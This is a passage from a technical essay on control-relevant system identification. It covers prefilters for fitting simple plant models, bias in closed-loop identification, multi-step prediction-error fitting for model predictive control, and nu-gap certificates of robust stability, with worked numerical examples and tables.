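where the approximation requires T̂m to be small. The part that the model error causes has the size |ŜT̂m(r − d)|. Setting its square equal to the integrand of the bias integral, for an input with a flat spectrum, gives the prefilter

D = H · Ĝ⁻¹ · Ŝ · T̂ · (r − d).

The factor H cancels the weighting the noise model would otherwise introduce, and r − d describes the kind of change the loop has to handle, such as a step. The rest is the ideal weight, with the designed sensitivity Ŝ replacing the unknown S0.

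An example of such a filter comes from a plant with a time constant of 10 seconds and a desired closed-loop time constant of 1 second. With Ĝ = 1/(10s + 1), T̂ = 1/(s + 1), Ŝ = s/(s + 1) and a step reference 1/s, the ratio D/H is (10s + 1)/(s + 1)². Its squared magnitude, which weights the model error, is 1 at very low frequencies, 25 at 1 radian per second and 0.01 at 100 radians per second. The weight peaks almost exactly at the crossover frequency of the designed loop.

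In the simplest version the engineer proceeds as follows.

1. Choose an input that excites the relevant frequencies. Álvarez and colleagues recommend the band from 1/(βτ_high) to α/τ_low, where τ_low and τ_high are low and high guesses of the plant's dominant time constant, β reflects the settling time, and α is how many times faster the closed loop should be than the plant. With guesses of 3 and 5 minutes, β = 3 and α = 2, the band runs from 0.067 to 0.67 radians per minute.
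2. Specify the closed-loop time constant and the type of reference or disturbance.
3. Insert a rough first-order guess for Ĝ into the formula for D, pass the recorded input and output through the filter, and fit the low-order model. For ARX models the guess cancels out, because H contains the same pole.
4. Connect the new controller to the model and compare the relative error with D. It should be small wherever D is large.

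A more careful version starts with a high-order ARX model. The engineer computes its impulse response, fits the low-order model to this noise-free response, recalculates D from the result, and repeats until the parameters settle. The engineer then checks that the model is stable and that |T̂m| stays below 1 at all frequencies. By the small-gain theorem, this condition ensures that the controller also stabilises a stable plant. If it fails, the engineer must accept a slower loop or a higher model order.

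Álvarez and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated plant, 1/(s + 1)⁵, with noisy data and a second-order ARX model. The controller based on the unfiltered model overshot by 30 per cent. The simple prefilter reduced the overshoot substantially, even though its model oscillated in open loop and fitted the plant's step response poorly. The iterative version had no overshoot and settled fastest of the three. In a second test, with output-error models and a faster target, the simple prefilter cut the overshoot from 20 to about 6 per cent. These are single simulations of one plant, and the best result in the first test came from identifying a high-order model and then reducing it with a control weight. The tests therefore support control-relevant weighting more than they support skipping the full model.

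Evidence from a real plant is more mixed. Rivera and colleagues applied the prefilters to data from a distillation column and found substantial improvements for output-error models and for partial least squares, a regression method for correlated data. They advised some caution with finite-impulse-response models and low-order ARX models. A simplified form of the idea has since become standard advice. MathWorks' documentation for its identification software suggests that users modeling a plant for control design might enhance the frequencies around the desired closed-loop bandwidth.

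### When the data come from a closed loop

Many plants already run under a controller, which the engineer wants to replace with a better one. Call the present controller C₁ and its sensitivity function S₁ = 1/(1 + G0C₁). The input is then u = C₁S₁(r − v). If the noise is negligible and H = 1, the bias integral becomes

∫ |G0 − G(θ)|² · |C₁S₁|² · |D|² Φr dω,

where Φr is the power of the reference. This looks very much like the squared difference between the achieved and designed loops, which is |G0 − Ĝ|²|C·S0·Ŝ|² at each frequency. Gevers notes that the two would be identical if C₁ were the new controller and the user chose the filter so that |D|²Φr = |Ŝ|². In a closed-loop experiment the plant itself supplies the weighting by its sensitivity function, which nobody could have computed in advance.

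Noise complicates this. The controller reacts to the disturbance, so the input contains part of it, and the cross term in the derivation no longer vanishes. With v = H0e, the prediction error is

ε = H⁻¹[(G0 − G(θ)) u + (H0 − H) e] + e.

Both noise models pass the current shock unchanged, so (H0 − H)e contains only earlier shocks, and some of those have reached the input through the controller. Least squares attributes the correlated part to the input and so to the plant. The limiting model then minimises ∫|G0 + B − G(θ)|²Φu/|H|² dω, where

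|B|² = (λ/Φu) · (Φuᵉ/Φu) · |H0 − H|².

Here λ is the variance of e, and Φuᵉ is the part of the input power that comes from the noise. The model approximates G0 + B instead of G0. Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, writes that B is small when the noise model is accurate, when the input contains little noise, or when the input is strong compared with the noise. Suppose that λ equals Φu at some frequency, a quarter of the input power comes from the noise, and H is off by 0.4. Then |B| is 0.2, as large as the plant gain near crossover in the two-frequency example.

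Enqvist illustrates the effect with 10,000 samples from a first-order plant under a proportional-integral controller. The noise requires a second-order model. An output-error model, which treats the noise as white, gave a biased frequency response even though it had the right order for the plant. A model with separate and sufficiently flexible noise dynamics was accurate.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to weight the fit with a prefilter. The prefilter and the noise model affect the estimate only through the ratio D/H, so choosing a filter for control has the same effect as changing the noise model, usually to a wrong one. In open loop, a wrong noise model only moves the bias to other frequencies, but under feedback it also adds the term B. Enqvist concludes that simple prefiltering does not work when the user fits a model directly to closed-loop input and output data, and gives several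 alternatives.

One approach is to fit a high-order ARX model and reduce it afterwards. In the example, a model with 50 past outputs and 100 past inputs was fairly accurate, and reducing it to first order improved it further. Another is the indirect method, in which the engineer fits the transfer function from reference to output and then solves for the plant, using the known controller. Ljung shows that the weight on |G0 − G|² then contains both |S₁|² and the squared sensitivity of the model under the same controller. With a suitable reference spectrum, the weighted error is the squared difference between the two loops, apart from the factor |C₁|², so the method applies the control-relevant weighting automatically. Ljung and Forssell (1999), in *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification*, approached the same method through the noise model, working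 out how to parameterise it so that the bias disappears. But the indirect method requires exact knowledge of the controller, and a saturating actuator is enough to violate this requirement.

The two-stage method avoids that requirement. The engineer first estimates the transfer function from reference to input and uses it to simulate the input that the reference alone would have caused. This simulated input is free of noise, so fitting a model from it to the measured output is in effect an open-loop problem, and the engineer can use any prefilter. Like the indirect method, the two-stage method needs a measured reference and typically gives estimates with more variance than a direct fit with a correct noise model.

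### Can anyone use a weight that depends on the answer?

The ideal weight depends on the plant, which is unknown and enters through S0, and on the controller, which the engineer will design only after fitting the model. Ljung writes the typical weighting as |Gd/G0|², where Gd is the desired closed loop, and adds "Not Known!(?)". The apparently perfect match between control error and prediction error fails for the same reason. If the controller depends on θ, the data that the new loop would generate also depend on θ, and Gevers points out that standard methods cannot minimise an expression in which θ appears everywhere.

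But the weight does not have to be very accurate. If the engineer in the two-frequency example triples the low-frequency weight from 0.01 to 0.03, the model changes from 0.208 to 0.223 and the real loop gain at the intended crossover falls from 0.96 to 0.90. Ljung also observes that a better weight does not by itself require a new experiment. The engineer can estimate G0 from the existing data, adjust the prefilter and fit again, and needs new data only to reduce the variance.

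Another solution is to use the present controller in place of the future one. Oomen and Bosgra, in *Robust-Control-Relevant Coprime Factor Identification*, start from the triangle inequality: the achieved cost is at most the designed cost plus the size of the difference between the real loop and the modelled loop. They minimise that difference with the present controller in both loops, and consider this justified if the controller is close enough to the best one. If it is not, the engineer can repeat the fit after each redesign. Schrama (1992), in *Accurate identification for control*, argued that separate identification and design steps practically entail this kind of iteration.

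Even an engineer who knew the ideal weight might not obtain the best simple model. De Bruyne and Gevers raised this possibility in the title of a 1994 conference paper, *Identification for control: can the optimal restricted complexity model always be identified?* The constant model provides an example for weighted open-loop fits. With any positive weights, g lies between 0.2 and 1. Suppose the rule of setting the controller gain to 1/g is too cautious for this plant, and a gain of 6 would perform best. The engineer would need g = 0.167, which no input spectrum or prefilter can produce. The engineer could instead change the design rule or do without a model. Hjalmarsson, Gunnarsson and Gevers (1994), in *A convergent iterative restricted complexity control design scheme*, showed that closed-loop data are enough to minimise a quadratic control cost without a model.

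A model fitted for one loop may also be wrong for the next. Gevers shows this with the second-order plant and first-order model used earlier to show the effect of a badly chosen input. The input now combines a slow wave of amplitude 1, at 0.1 radians per second, with a fast wave of amplitude 0.2, at 1 radian per second. The first fit, in open loop, leads to a controller gain of 4.5, which keeps the plant stable. Gevers then closes the loop, applies the same two waves as the reference and fits again. The controller has changed the plant's input. Relative to the slow wave, the fast wave is now 9.4 times as strong as before and has about 88 times as much weight in the fit. The new model leads to a gain of 25.7, which makes the loop unstable. The example shows that closed-loop data alone do not guarantee a suitable weighting, but it is not a fair test of a carefully weighted fit, because Gevers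 used no prefilter and a very aggressive design rule.

### What the engineer gives up

Ljung's main reservation is that a prefilter only allows a lower order over a narrower band, and does not reduce the total error of a model that has already passed validation. In simulated data from an example by Schrama, models of order two and four failed Ljung's validation test, and the first to pass had order nine. After Ljung filtered the data to a band around the second peak of the frequency response, a model of order four passed, but it was not validated outside the band. Ljung therefore accepts simple models for control design but recommends also keeping a validated model to determine how much robustness the controller needs.

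It is less clear which route gives the smaller variance. According to 2001 work with Johnston that Gevers cites, reducing a high-order model gives a low-order model for control with more variance than identifying one directly for control. Tjärnström's theorem points the other way, but it does not cover reduction weighted for control, so both results may be correct under their own conditions.

In *Towards Model Order Selection for Robust-Control-Relevant System Identification*, Tacx, de Rozario and Oomen found in simulations that the model order depends on the control objective. An engineer who later wants a faster loop may therefore need a more complex model as well as a different weight.

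## Prediction errors over many steps for model predictive control

The ideal weighting for a simple model depends on a controller that does not exist yet. In model predictive control, or MPC, the engineer at least knows in advance which forecasts the controller will use. At every sample, an MPC controller forecasts the output over the next P samples, the horizon, for different input sequences. It picks the sequence that minimises a cost such as

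Σₖ [r(t+k) − ŷ(t+k | t)]² + a penalty on changes in the input, for k = 1 to P,

applies the first input of that sequence, and repeats the calculation one sample later with a new measurement. The process industries use MPC widely, partly because the optimisation can respect limits on inputs and outputs.

The tracking error k steps ahead, r − y, is the planned error r − ŷ plus the forecast error ŷ − y. The controller uses all P forecasts to choose the first input, but standard identification penalises only one-step-ahead errors. *Identification for long-range predictive control* (Shook, Mohtadi and Shah, 1991) showed that multi-step controllers frequently produced unstable loops when their model parameters came from ordinary least squares on unfiltered data. Engineers already knew they had to band-pass filter the data first to get satisfactory results. Later theory explains why filtering helps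 and how to choose the filter.

Fitting over many steps is unnecessary if the model family contains the plant and its noise, because the maximum-likelihood model then gives the best forecasts at every step. Jørgensen and Jørgensen (2007), in *MPC-Relevant Prediction-Error Identification*, argue that an MPC model never meets this condition. Designers add integrators to the model so that the controller removes steady errors, and these integrators are usually not in the plant. The purpose of the fit should therefore be to give the controller good forecasts rather than to find accurate parameters.

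### The criterion and its prefilter

The obvious remedy is to fit the model to errors at all steps of the horizon:

J(θ) = Σₖ Σₜ [y(t+k) − ŷ(t+k | t, θ)]², for k = 1 to P.

The forecast uses outputs up to time t and the recorded inputs after that. The fitting objective has the same form as the tracking part of the control cost, with the measured output in place of the reference. The controller minimizes its cost by choosing inputs for a fixed model, whereas the engineer fits the model to data already recorded. Shook, Mohtadi and Shah (1992) call the two objectives dual in *A control-relevant identification strategy for GPC* (generalized predictive control, a form of MPC). They showed that under certain conditions the dual objective yields the best process model for predictive control, and that for long records the fit is equivalent to ordinary least squares on suitably filtered data.

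The derivation starts from the noise model, H = 1 + h₁z⁻¹ + h₂z⁻² + …, which describes how each shock carries over into later samples. At time t, the engineer can reconstruct the shocks up to t from the data, so the forecast already includes their later effects. The k-step error therefore consists only of the errors that arise after t:

εₖ(t+k) = ε(t+k) + h₁ε(t+k−1) + … + hₖ₋₁ε(t+1) = Lₖ ε(t+k),

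where ε is the one-step error and Lₖ consists of the first k terms of H. By Parseval's theorem, the mean square of the k-step error is the integral of |Lₖ|² times the spectrum of ε. Adding up the steps gives

(1/2π) ∫ (Σₖ |Lₖ|²) Φε dω.

One-step identification with a prefilter D minimises the same expression with |D|² in place of the sum. The two criteria agree if

|D|² = |L₁|² + |L₂|² + … + |L_P|²,

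and standard routines for spectral factorisation can compute a filter with this magnitude. In the bias integral, the weight on the model error becomes Φu·Σₖ|Lₖ|²/|H|².

If H = 1/(1 − 0.8z⁻¹), a disturbance that shrinks by a fifth each sample, then Lₖ/H is 1 − 0.8ᵏz⁻ᵏ. For a flat input spectrum, a one-step fit weights the model error by 0.04 at zero frequency and 3.24 at the highest frequency, a ratio of 81. Averaged over five steps, the weights are 0.24 and 1.55, a ratio of about 6. Over 25 steps, they are 0.75 and 1.11. A longer horizon therefore reduces the emphasis that ordinary least squares puts on high frequencies.

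In *Bias Distribution in MPC Relevant Identification* (2002), Gopaluni, Patwardhan and Shah used this noise model with a third-order plant and a single-pole model. As they extended the horizon from 1 to 50 samples, the fit improved markedly at low frequencies and got worse at high ones. They acknowledged that there was not yet clear proof that such models perform better in closed loop. MPC replans after every sample, so an error in a distant forecast matters only if it changes the next input.

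As the horizon grows, Lₖ contains more of H, so the ratio Lₖ/H tends to 1 and the weight becomes flat. The fit then approaches an output-error fit, in which the model simulates the whole record from the inputs alone. Farina and Piroddi proved this for stable systems and open-loop data in *Some Convergence Properties of Multi-Step Prediction Error Identification Criteria* (2008). If α is the magnitude of the model's slowest pole, the k-step criterion approaches the simulation criterion at least as fast as αᵏ. For the average over steps 1 to k, the bound shrinks more slowly, in proportion to α/((1 − α)k). With α = 0.8 and k = 20, these factors are 0.012 and 0.2. An output-error fit estimates the plant correctly even with the wrong noise model, and multi-step fits with long horizons largely share this advantage. At a moderate horizon, the criterion keeps some emphasis on high frequencies, which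 forecasts for the first few steps need.

### Why the noise model matters

If the noise is white, H = 1 and every Lₖ equals 1. Past errors then contain no information about future ones, and the multi-step fit is identical to the one-step fit. The two fits differ only because of the noise model, so a wrong noise model produces the wrong filter.

In *MPC relevant identification: tuning the noise model* (2004), Gopaluni, Patwardhan and Shah therefore focus on fitting the noise model. They first fit a long finite-impulse-response model to the plant by least squares. With open-loop data and enough terms, this model has almost no bias. They then subtract its output from the measured output and choose the noise model that minimises the multi-step prediction errors for the residual. If the noise model includes an integrator, this second step reduces to a quadratic program, which standard software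 solves reliably.

This method makes sense only if the controller uses the noise model. In *Recent Advances and Challenges in Process Identification*, Jørgensen and Lee report that industrial designers rarely use it, perhaps because they doubt that disturbances during an experiment resemble those in normal operation. Jørgensen and Lee consider omitting it somewhat dangerous, because identification fits the plant and noise models to work together as a single predictor.

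In *Model Predictive Control Relevant Identification*, Romano, Potts and Garcia compared the main methods on a simulated third-order plant with a random-walk disturbance. They used a one-pole plant model and a horizon of 8 samples, repeated the test with 100 noise realisations, and measured the multi-step errors on fresh data. The standard one-step fit, with separate plant and noise dynamics, had a mean error of 0.0209 on noisier data and 0.0172 on cleaner data. Tuning the noise model reduced these to 0.0178 and 0.0056. Huang and Wang's method, which computes the filter using the noise model from a preliminary one-step fit, had errors of 0.0111 and 0.0074.

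The two multi-step methods based on ARX models did much worse than the standard fit, with errors between 0.05 and 0.15. An ARX model is not flexible enough to describe this disturbance, which mattered more in this test than the choice of horizon.

On a simulated distillation column, the same researchers found almost no advantage in multi-step fitting. Over 40 steps, Huang and Wang's method and the standard one-step fit predicted about equally well, and predictive controllers based on the two models performed almost identically. Tuning the noise model failed because it produced unstable predictors. When the researchers deliberately set one delay in the model wrong by one sample, the squared control error for the product's impurity rose by about 16 per cent with the one-step model but did not rise with Huang and Wang's. This result comes from one simulated plant, but it agrees with the theory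 that multi-step fitting helps mainly when the model structure is wrong.

### A first-order model of a second-order signal

A small example without an input shows how iterating a one-step model goes wrong. Let

y(t) = 0.5y(t−1) + 0.4y(t−2) + e(t).

The correlation between outputs k samples apart, ρₖ, is 0.833, 0.817, 0.742 and 0.698 for k = 1 to 4. Suppose the engineer chooses the first-order model ŷ(t+1) = a·y(t). With unlimited data, a one-step fit gives a = ρ₁ = 0.833. Iterating the model multiplies the forecast by a at each step, so the coefficients for steps 1 to 4 are 0.833, 0.694, 0.579 and 0.482. The best coefficient for forecasting y(t+k) from y(t) alone is ρₖ, so the iterated forecasts fall towards zero too quickly.

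A forecast with coefficient c has a squared error of 1 − 2cρₖ + c², as a fraction of the signal's variance. The table compares four approaches. The third column shows the single first-order model that minimises the sum of this error over all four steps, which has a = 0.905.

| Steps ahead | First-order, one-step fit, iterated | First-order, fitted to steps 1–4 | Separate coefficient for each step | Second-order, one-step fit, iterated |
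|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.306 | 0.311 | 0.306 | 0.257 |
| 2 | 0.348 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.321 |
| 3 | 0.476 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.429 |
| 4 | 0.560 | 0.514 | 0.513 | 0.500 |

The multi-step fit has a slightly larger error at the first step but comes within 0.001 of the best value at the fourth. Separate coefficients add almost nothing here. The second-order model, fitted one step ahead and iterated, predicts better than the others at every step. The errors that build up in the iterated first-order model are bias from the missing second lag.

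The example also shows a limit of the prefilter equivalence, which assumes a given noise model. There is no input, so the noise model is the whole model, and the filter depends on the parameter that the engineer wants to estimate. The procedure of Shook and colleagues, as Romano and colleagues describe it, computes the filter from the current model, filters the data, fits the model again by least squares, and repeats these steps until the parameters settle. In this example a settles at 0.965 instead of 0.905. The total error over the four steps is then 1.685, hardly better than the 1.690 of the plain one-step fit and clearly worse than the 1.608 of the direct minimum. Each round treats the filter as fixed, even though changing a also changes the filter. In Romano and colleagues' simulation on noisier data, the alternating procedure also did worse than a direct numerical search with an ARX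 model, with an error of 0.153 against 0.079.

### Three ways to forecast over a horizon

In 2001, Rossiter and Kouvaritakis proposed fitting one predictor for each step of the horizon and using all P of them in the controller. The separate coefficients in the table are a simple case of this method. The adaptive controller MUSMAR already worked in a similar way. Terzi, Fagiano and colleagues, in *Learning-based predictive control for linear systems*, also use a separately optimised model for each step in the MPC cost.

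| | One-step model, iterated | One model fitted to all steps | One predictor per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias if the model is too simple | largest over the horizon | intermediate | smallest |
| Variance if the model is right | smallest | intermediate | largest |
| Optimisation | convex for ARX models | not convex in general | convex for linear predictors |
| Computation | one least-squares problem | numerical search, or repeated filtering and refitting | P least-squares problems, with more parameters for longer horizons |

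Fitting one model to all steps is harder because iterating the model raises its parameters to powers. In the example, J is a polynomial of degree eight in a, and it curves downwards near a = 0. It still has only one minimum between −1 and 1, but with more parameters a search may stop at a local minimum. If each step has its own predictor with its own coefficients, each predictor can be fitted by ordinary linear regression.

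Fitting a separate predictor for each step takes many more parameters than fitting a one-step model. For one input and one output, a first-order one-step model has two parameters. Twenty separate predictors, each using the current output and all 20 planned inputs, have 420. Gopaluni and colleagues objected to the method because more parameters mean more variance. Romano and colleagues left it out of their comparison, partly because of the data it needs and partly because most MPC algorithms expect a single model.

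### When long-horizon fitting helps

In machine learning, compounding error is the growth of forecast errors when a model takes its own output as its next input. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound for it. If one step of the model multiplies the distance between two states by at most L, and each step adds an error of at most ε, the error after H steps is at most ε(1 + L + … + Lᴴ⁻¹). For 20 steps, this bound is about 57ε if L = 1.1, but less than 9ε if L = 0.9. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) proposed a remedy much like that of Rossiter and Kouvaritakis: a model that directly outputs the result of a whole sequence of actions. The paper found that this model led to better choices of action than a one-step model.

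The bound takes the one-step error as given, and a one-step fit may make that error very small. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the case where the model is learned from N samples. It extends their 2025 conference paper, *Learning with Imperfect Models*, which compared only iterated one-step models and separate predictors. The 2026 paper adds a single model fitted to all steps and also considers control.

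Somalwar and colleagues first assume a linear system whose full state is measured without noise. All three methods then approach the best possible forecast, and the avoidable part of the squared error shrinks as 1/N. They prove that for long records the iterated one-step model has the smallest avoidable error, followed by the single model fitted to all steps and then by the separate predictors. For the scalar system x(t+1) = a·x(t) + w(t) with unit noise variance and a = 0.5, their formulas give an avoidable error at four steps of 0.25/N for the iterated model and 2.17/N for a separate predictor. With a = 0.9, the errors are 8.50/N and 10.43/N. Iteration magnifies the error in a slowly decaying system, but a separate predictor is still worse because it is fitted to targets that contain four steps of accumulated noise.

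The order reverses if the sensors measure only part of the state, or measure it with noise, and the model treats the current measurement as the whole state. Each method then has a bias error, smallest for separate predictors and largest for the iterated one-step model. In one example, the true dynamics have both eigenvalues at 0.9, but the one-step coefficient converges to 0.99. The model's forecasts therefore decay far too slowly, the opposite of the mistake in the second-order example above. Simulations with 2,500 data sets of up to 3,000 samples confirmed both rankings for a horizon of five steps. The rankings also held for a nonlinear system with two states, with 300 samples per data set and horizons from 5 to 25.

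Somalwar and colleagues then used the models in a predictive controller with a horizon of 20. When the sensors gave noisy measurements of only part of a two-state system, in some cases only the separate predictors gave a stable loop. They show this with numerical examples but leave open exactly when it happens.

With full measurements, the iterated one-step model gave the best control, in line with the paper's theory. The single model fitted to all steps led to worse control than the separate predictors, even though it had predicted better. A prediction error summed over the whole horizon matches the purpose of an MPC model more closely than a one-step error does, but it does not measure how much each mistake degrades control.

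All three methods compared here use only the current measurement to forecast. In the second-order example, adding one past output improved the forecasts more than either kind of multi-step fitting. An engineer whose one-step model forecasts badly over the horizon should therefore first check whether it uses enough past data. Multi-step fitting is more useful when the model has to stay simple, or when its structure is wrong in a way that more past data cannot correct.

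## The view that a model should be judged by how it behaves under feedback

A control-weighted or multi-step fit makes it more likely that a controller will work on the plant, but the engineer finds out only after switching it on. Specialists in robust control look for a certificate, which is a proof in advance that a controller designed on the model will also stabilise the plant. The proof relies on a bound on the difference between the two. The nu-gap, the distance used earlier to compare 100/(s + 1) with 100/(s − 1), is a measure of that difference. The control theorist Glenn Vinnicombe defined it for linear systems in *Frequency domain uncertainty and the graph topology* (1993).

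### Why a small error is not a certificate

The most obvious measure of a model's error is the largest value of |G0 − Ĝ| over all frequencies. Young (1998), in *Some Function-Theoretic Issues in Feedback Stabilisation*, explains that two plants are close by this measure if the same input of unit energy produces nearly the same output from both. Such closeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for the two plants to behave similarly under feedback.

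Feedback also makes the plants 1/(s + 0.01) and 1/(s − 0.01) behave alike. They differ by 200 at zero frequency, but under unit feedback they become 1/(s + 1.01) and 1/(s + 0.99). By contrast, the model 1/(s + 1) and the plant 1/(s + 1) + 0.001/(s − 1) differ by at most 0.001 at any frequency but behave differently under feedback. Every positive proportional gain keeps the model stable, but no proportional gain stabilises the plant.

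Early robust control theory avoided the second problem by assuming that the plant and the model have the same number of unstable poles. Young objects that the solution method needs this assumption but engineering gives no reason for it. A plant and a good model of it can easily have different numbers of unstable poles, as 1/(s + 0.01) and 1/(s − 0.01) do.

### The stability margin and the nu-gap

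Vinnicombe's certificate compares two numbers, one for the loop and one for the model error. The number for the loop is the stability margin b(P, C), where P may be the plant or a model. Disturbances can enter a loop at the plant's input and at the sensor, and they affect both u and y, which makes four transfer functions. At each frequency there is a largest factor by which the loop amplifies the combined disturbances, and b is the inverse of the worst of these factors. With one input and one output,

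b(P, C) = min over ω of |1 + PC| / [√(1 + |P|²) · √(1 + |C|²)]

if C stabilises P, and b = 0 if it does not. The margin lies between 0 and 1, and larger is better.

The nu-gap between two systems has a similar form:

δ(P₁, P₂) = max over ω of |P₁ − P₂| / [√(1 + |P₁|²) · √(1 + |P₂|²)],

provided that a condition on unstable poles holds. The square roots determine which errors count. Gains of 100 and 1,000 are only 0.009 apart, and so are gains of 0.01 and 0.001, but gains of 1 and 2 are 0.32 apart. The distance therefore emphasises frequencies where the gain is near 1. If the controller's own gain is also about 1, that is the crossover region, where a simple model most needs to be accurate. Bombois, Gevers and Scorletti (2000), in *A Measure of Robust Stability for an Identified Set*, describe the expression as the distance between two points on a sphere of diameter 1, onto which they project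 the two frequency responses. An infinite gain is just another point on the sphere, so a model such as 1/s causes no difficulty.

The formula alone does not account for instability, because it uses only the sizes and phases of sine waves. It would put 1/(s + 1) within 0.001 of the plant that no proportional gain can stabilise. Vinnicombe therefore added a winding-number condition. As the frequency runs from minus to plus infinity, 1 + P₂*P₁, where the star denotes the complex conjugate, traces a closed curve. The number of times this curve winds around zero must offset any difference in the number of unstable poles. If it does not, or if the curve passes through zero, the distance is 1 by definition. For 1/(s + 0.01) and 1/(s − 0.01), the curve winds around zero once, which matches the one extra unstable pole, and the distance is 0.02. For the earlier pair, the curve does not wind around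 zero, and the distance is 1.

Vinnicombe proved that if b(Ĝ, C) is larger than δ(Ĝ, G0), the controller C also stabilises the plant, and

arcsin b(G0, C) ≥ arcsin b(Ĝ, C) − arcsin δ(Ĝ, G0).

If we express margin and gap as angles, model error reduces the margin by at most the gap. *On validating closed-loop behaviour from noisy frequency response measurements* (Date and Cantoni, 2004) gives this inequality separately for each frequency, along with bounds on performance. The difference between the two closed loops, taken over all four transfer functions, is at least the distance at that frequency and at most that distance divided by the product of the two margins. With one input and one output, the upper bound is exact and extends the identity (G0 − Ĝ)·C·S0·Ŝ from one transfer function to four.

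The theorem is tight for the worst plant. Young states that a controller stabilises every plant within a distance β of the model if and only if its margin on the model exceeds β. If the margin is 0.3, some plant at a distance of 0.3 will be unstable under that controller, so no stronger guarantee is possible from the margin and the gap alone. The older gap metric, which Zames and El-Sakkary introduced in 1980, has the same property, but it is harder to compute and never smaller than the nu-gap. Vinnicombe showed that no metric smaller than the nu-gap has this property. The bound need not be tight for a particular plant, which may keep far more of its margin than the theorem guarantees.

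### The distance depends on the intended loop

Skelton's example, with the plant 1/(s + 1) and the model 1/s, shows how the certificate works. Suppose the engineer intends to use a gain K and counts it as part of the plant, which leaves a controller of 1. The plant is then K/(s + 1), the model is K/s, and the distance at frequency ω is

K / [√(ω² + K²) · √(1 + ω² + K²)].

This is largest at zero frequency, so the nu-gap is 1/√(1 + K²). Under unit feedback, K/s has a margin of 1/√2, or 0.707, for every K, which is the largest margin any controller achieves on this model. The table also includes the reverse example, in which the model K/(s + 1) leaves out the plant's small extra lag, and the margin on that model is also 0.707.

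| Plant | Model | K | Nu-gap | Guaranteed margin on the plant | Actual margin on the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K/(s + 1) | K/s | 1 | 0.707 | none | 0.707 |
| K/(s + 1) | K/s | 10 | 0.0995 | 0.633 | 0.707 |
| K/(s + 1) | K/s | 100 | 0.010 | 0.700 | 0.707 |
| K/((s + 1)(0.1s + 1)) | K/(s + 1) | 1 | 0.085 | 0.644 | 0.670 |
| K/((s + 1)(0.1s + 1)) | K/(s + 1) | 10 | 0.437 | 0.327 | 0.447 |
| K/((s + 1)(0.1s + 1)) | K/(s + 1) | 100 | 0.820 | none | 0.170 |

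As the step responses suggested, a higher gain brings K/s closer to its plant but takes K/(s + 1) further from the plant with the lag. An engineer who accepted K/(s + 1) at a gain of 1 and then raised the gain to 100 would find no certificate, and the plant's margin does fall, to 0.17. K/s has no certificate at K = 1 either, but there the plant's margin is as good as the model's. A missing certificate may therefore mean that the plant's margin is dangerously small, or only that the bound is too cautious for this plant.

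The result also depends on whether the engineer counts the gain as part of the plant or the controller. If K = 10 belongs to the controller, the systems to compare are 1/(s + 1) and 1/s. Their gap is 0.707, and the margin of 1/s under a gain of 10 is 0.0995. The two values have swapped, so the test no longer guarantees stability, although the physical loop is the same. The nu-gap is informative only if the rest of the controller has a gain near 1. Engineers therefore put most of the intended controller into filters called weights and compare the weighted plant with the weighted model.

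### Choosing a model by its nu-gap

A certificate can also serve as a fitting criterion. The margin on the plant is at least the margin on the model minus the gap, so a good model makes this difference large. *A combined iterative scheme for identification and control redesigns* (Date and Lanzon, 2004) optimises the model, the weights and the controller in turn, because optimising them together is intractable.

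The engineer measures the plant's frequency response and chooses weights that give the weighted plant the desired loop gain, high at low frequencies and low at high ones. An optimisation routine searches for the model with the smallest worst-case distance from the weighted plant at the measured frequencies. It then adjusts the weights and the model together, which may reduce the distance without violating the specified loop gain. A standard method computes the controller with the largest margin on the model, and the weights become part of the controller that the engineer installs. If the distance is not much smaller than the margin, the engineer repeats the fit on the same data.

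Date and Lanzon tested the procedure on a simulated unstable plant with two inputs and two outputs, using noise-free responses at 50 frequencies. The final model had order nine. Its largest distance from the weighted plant was 0.0464 at the measured frequencies, and the full nu-gap was 0.0476. The best controller had a margin of 0.292 on the model, just below the 0.3 that Date and Lanzon consider adequate in most cases. Its margin on the weighted plant was 0.248. Vinnicombe's inequality guarantees at least 0.246, so the bound was hardly conservative here. The model fitted well around crossover and less well where the gain was very high or very low.

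The difference between 0.0464 and 0.0476 is small, but a narrow resonance between two measured frequencies could make the true gap much larger than the measured one. Date and Lanzon warn that flexible structures often have such resonances. Noise causes a further loss equal to the distance between the measured and true responses, and only a better experiment can reduce it.

### Sets of plants around a model

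A bound on the nu-gap defines a ball of plants around the model. Robust control also uses other uncertainty sets, which differ in the plants they include.

The simplest form is additive uncertainty, Ĝ + Δ, where a frequency-dependent bound limits the size of Δ. It is easy to draw on a frequency plot, but it needs the assumption about unstable poles that Young objected to. Coprime-factor uncertainty avoids that assumption by writing the model as a ratio of two stable transfer functions and allowing small stable errors in each. For example, 1/(s − 0.01) is the ratio of 1/(s + 1) to (s − 0.01)/(s + 1). Adding 0.02/(s + 1) to the denominator, an error of at most 0.02, gives 1/(s + 0.01). The set therefore contains both stable and unstable plants.

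Dual Youla uncertainty makes use of something that engineers with a running loop already know: the present controller stabilises the plant. With the model written as Nx/Dx and the controller as Nc/Dc, all ratios of stable transfer functions, the set consists of

(Nx + DcΔ) / (Dx − NcΔ),

with Δ stable and bounded. As Gevers notes, it mirrors the Youla–Kucera formula for all controllers that stabilise a given plant. Every plant in the set is stable under the present controller, so the designer need not guard against plants that the running loop has already ruled out.

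A set of models can exclude impossible plants and still be a poor guide to performance, because an error of a given size may be harmless in one direction and serious in another. In *Multivariable Feedback Relevant System Identification of a Wafer Stepper System*, de Callafon and Van den Hof (2001) formulated and estimated a control-relevant set of models for a machine that positions silicon wafers during chip production. Oomen and Bosgra later found a way to choose the two factors, using the present controller and the performance weights, so that the largest weighted error in the factors equals the largest weighted difference between the two closed loops. A bound on the factor error therefore also limits the difference in closed-loop behavior.

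Oomen and Bosgra tried the fit on a steel beam 500 mm long and 2 mm thick, a prototype for precise positioning systems, with sensors accurate to one micrometre. The existing controller had a bandwidth of about 15 Hz, and they chose the weights to target 40 Hz. From responses at 250 frequencies, the method produced an eighth-order model that reproduced the resonances at 10, 35 and 185 Hz. It described the largest open-loop resonance, near 3 Hz, inaccurately, because that resonance hardly affects the control criterion. They did not compute an uncertainty set or a faster controller for the beam, so the experiment supports their choice of model but does not test a guarantee.

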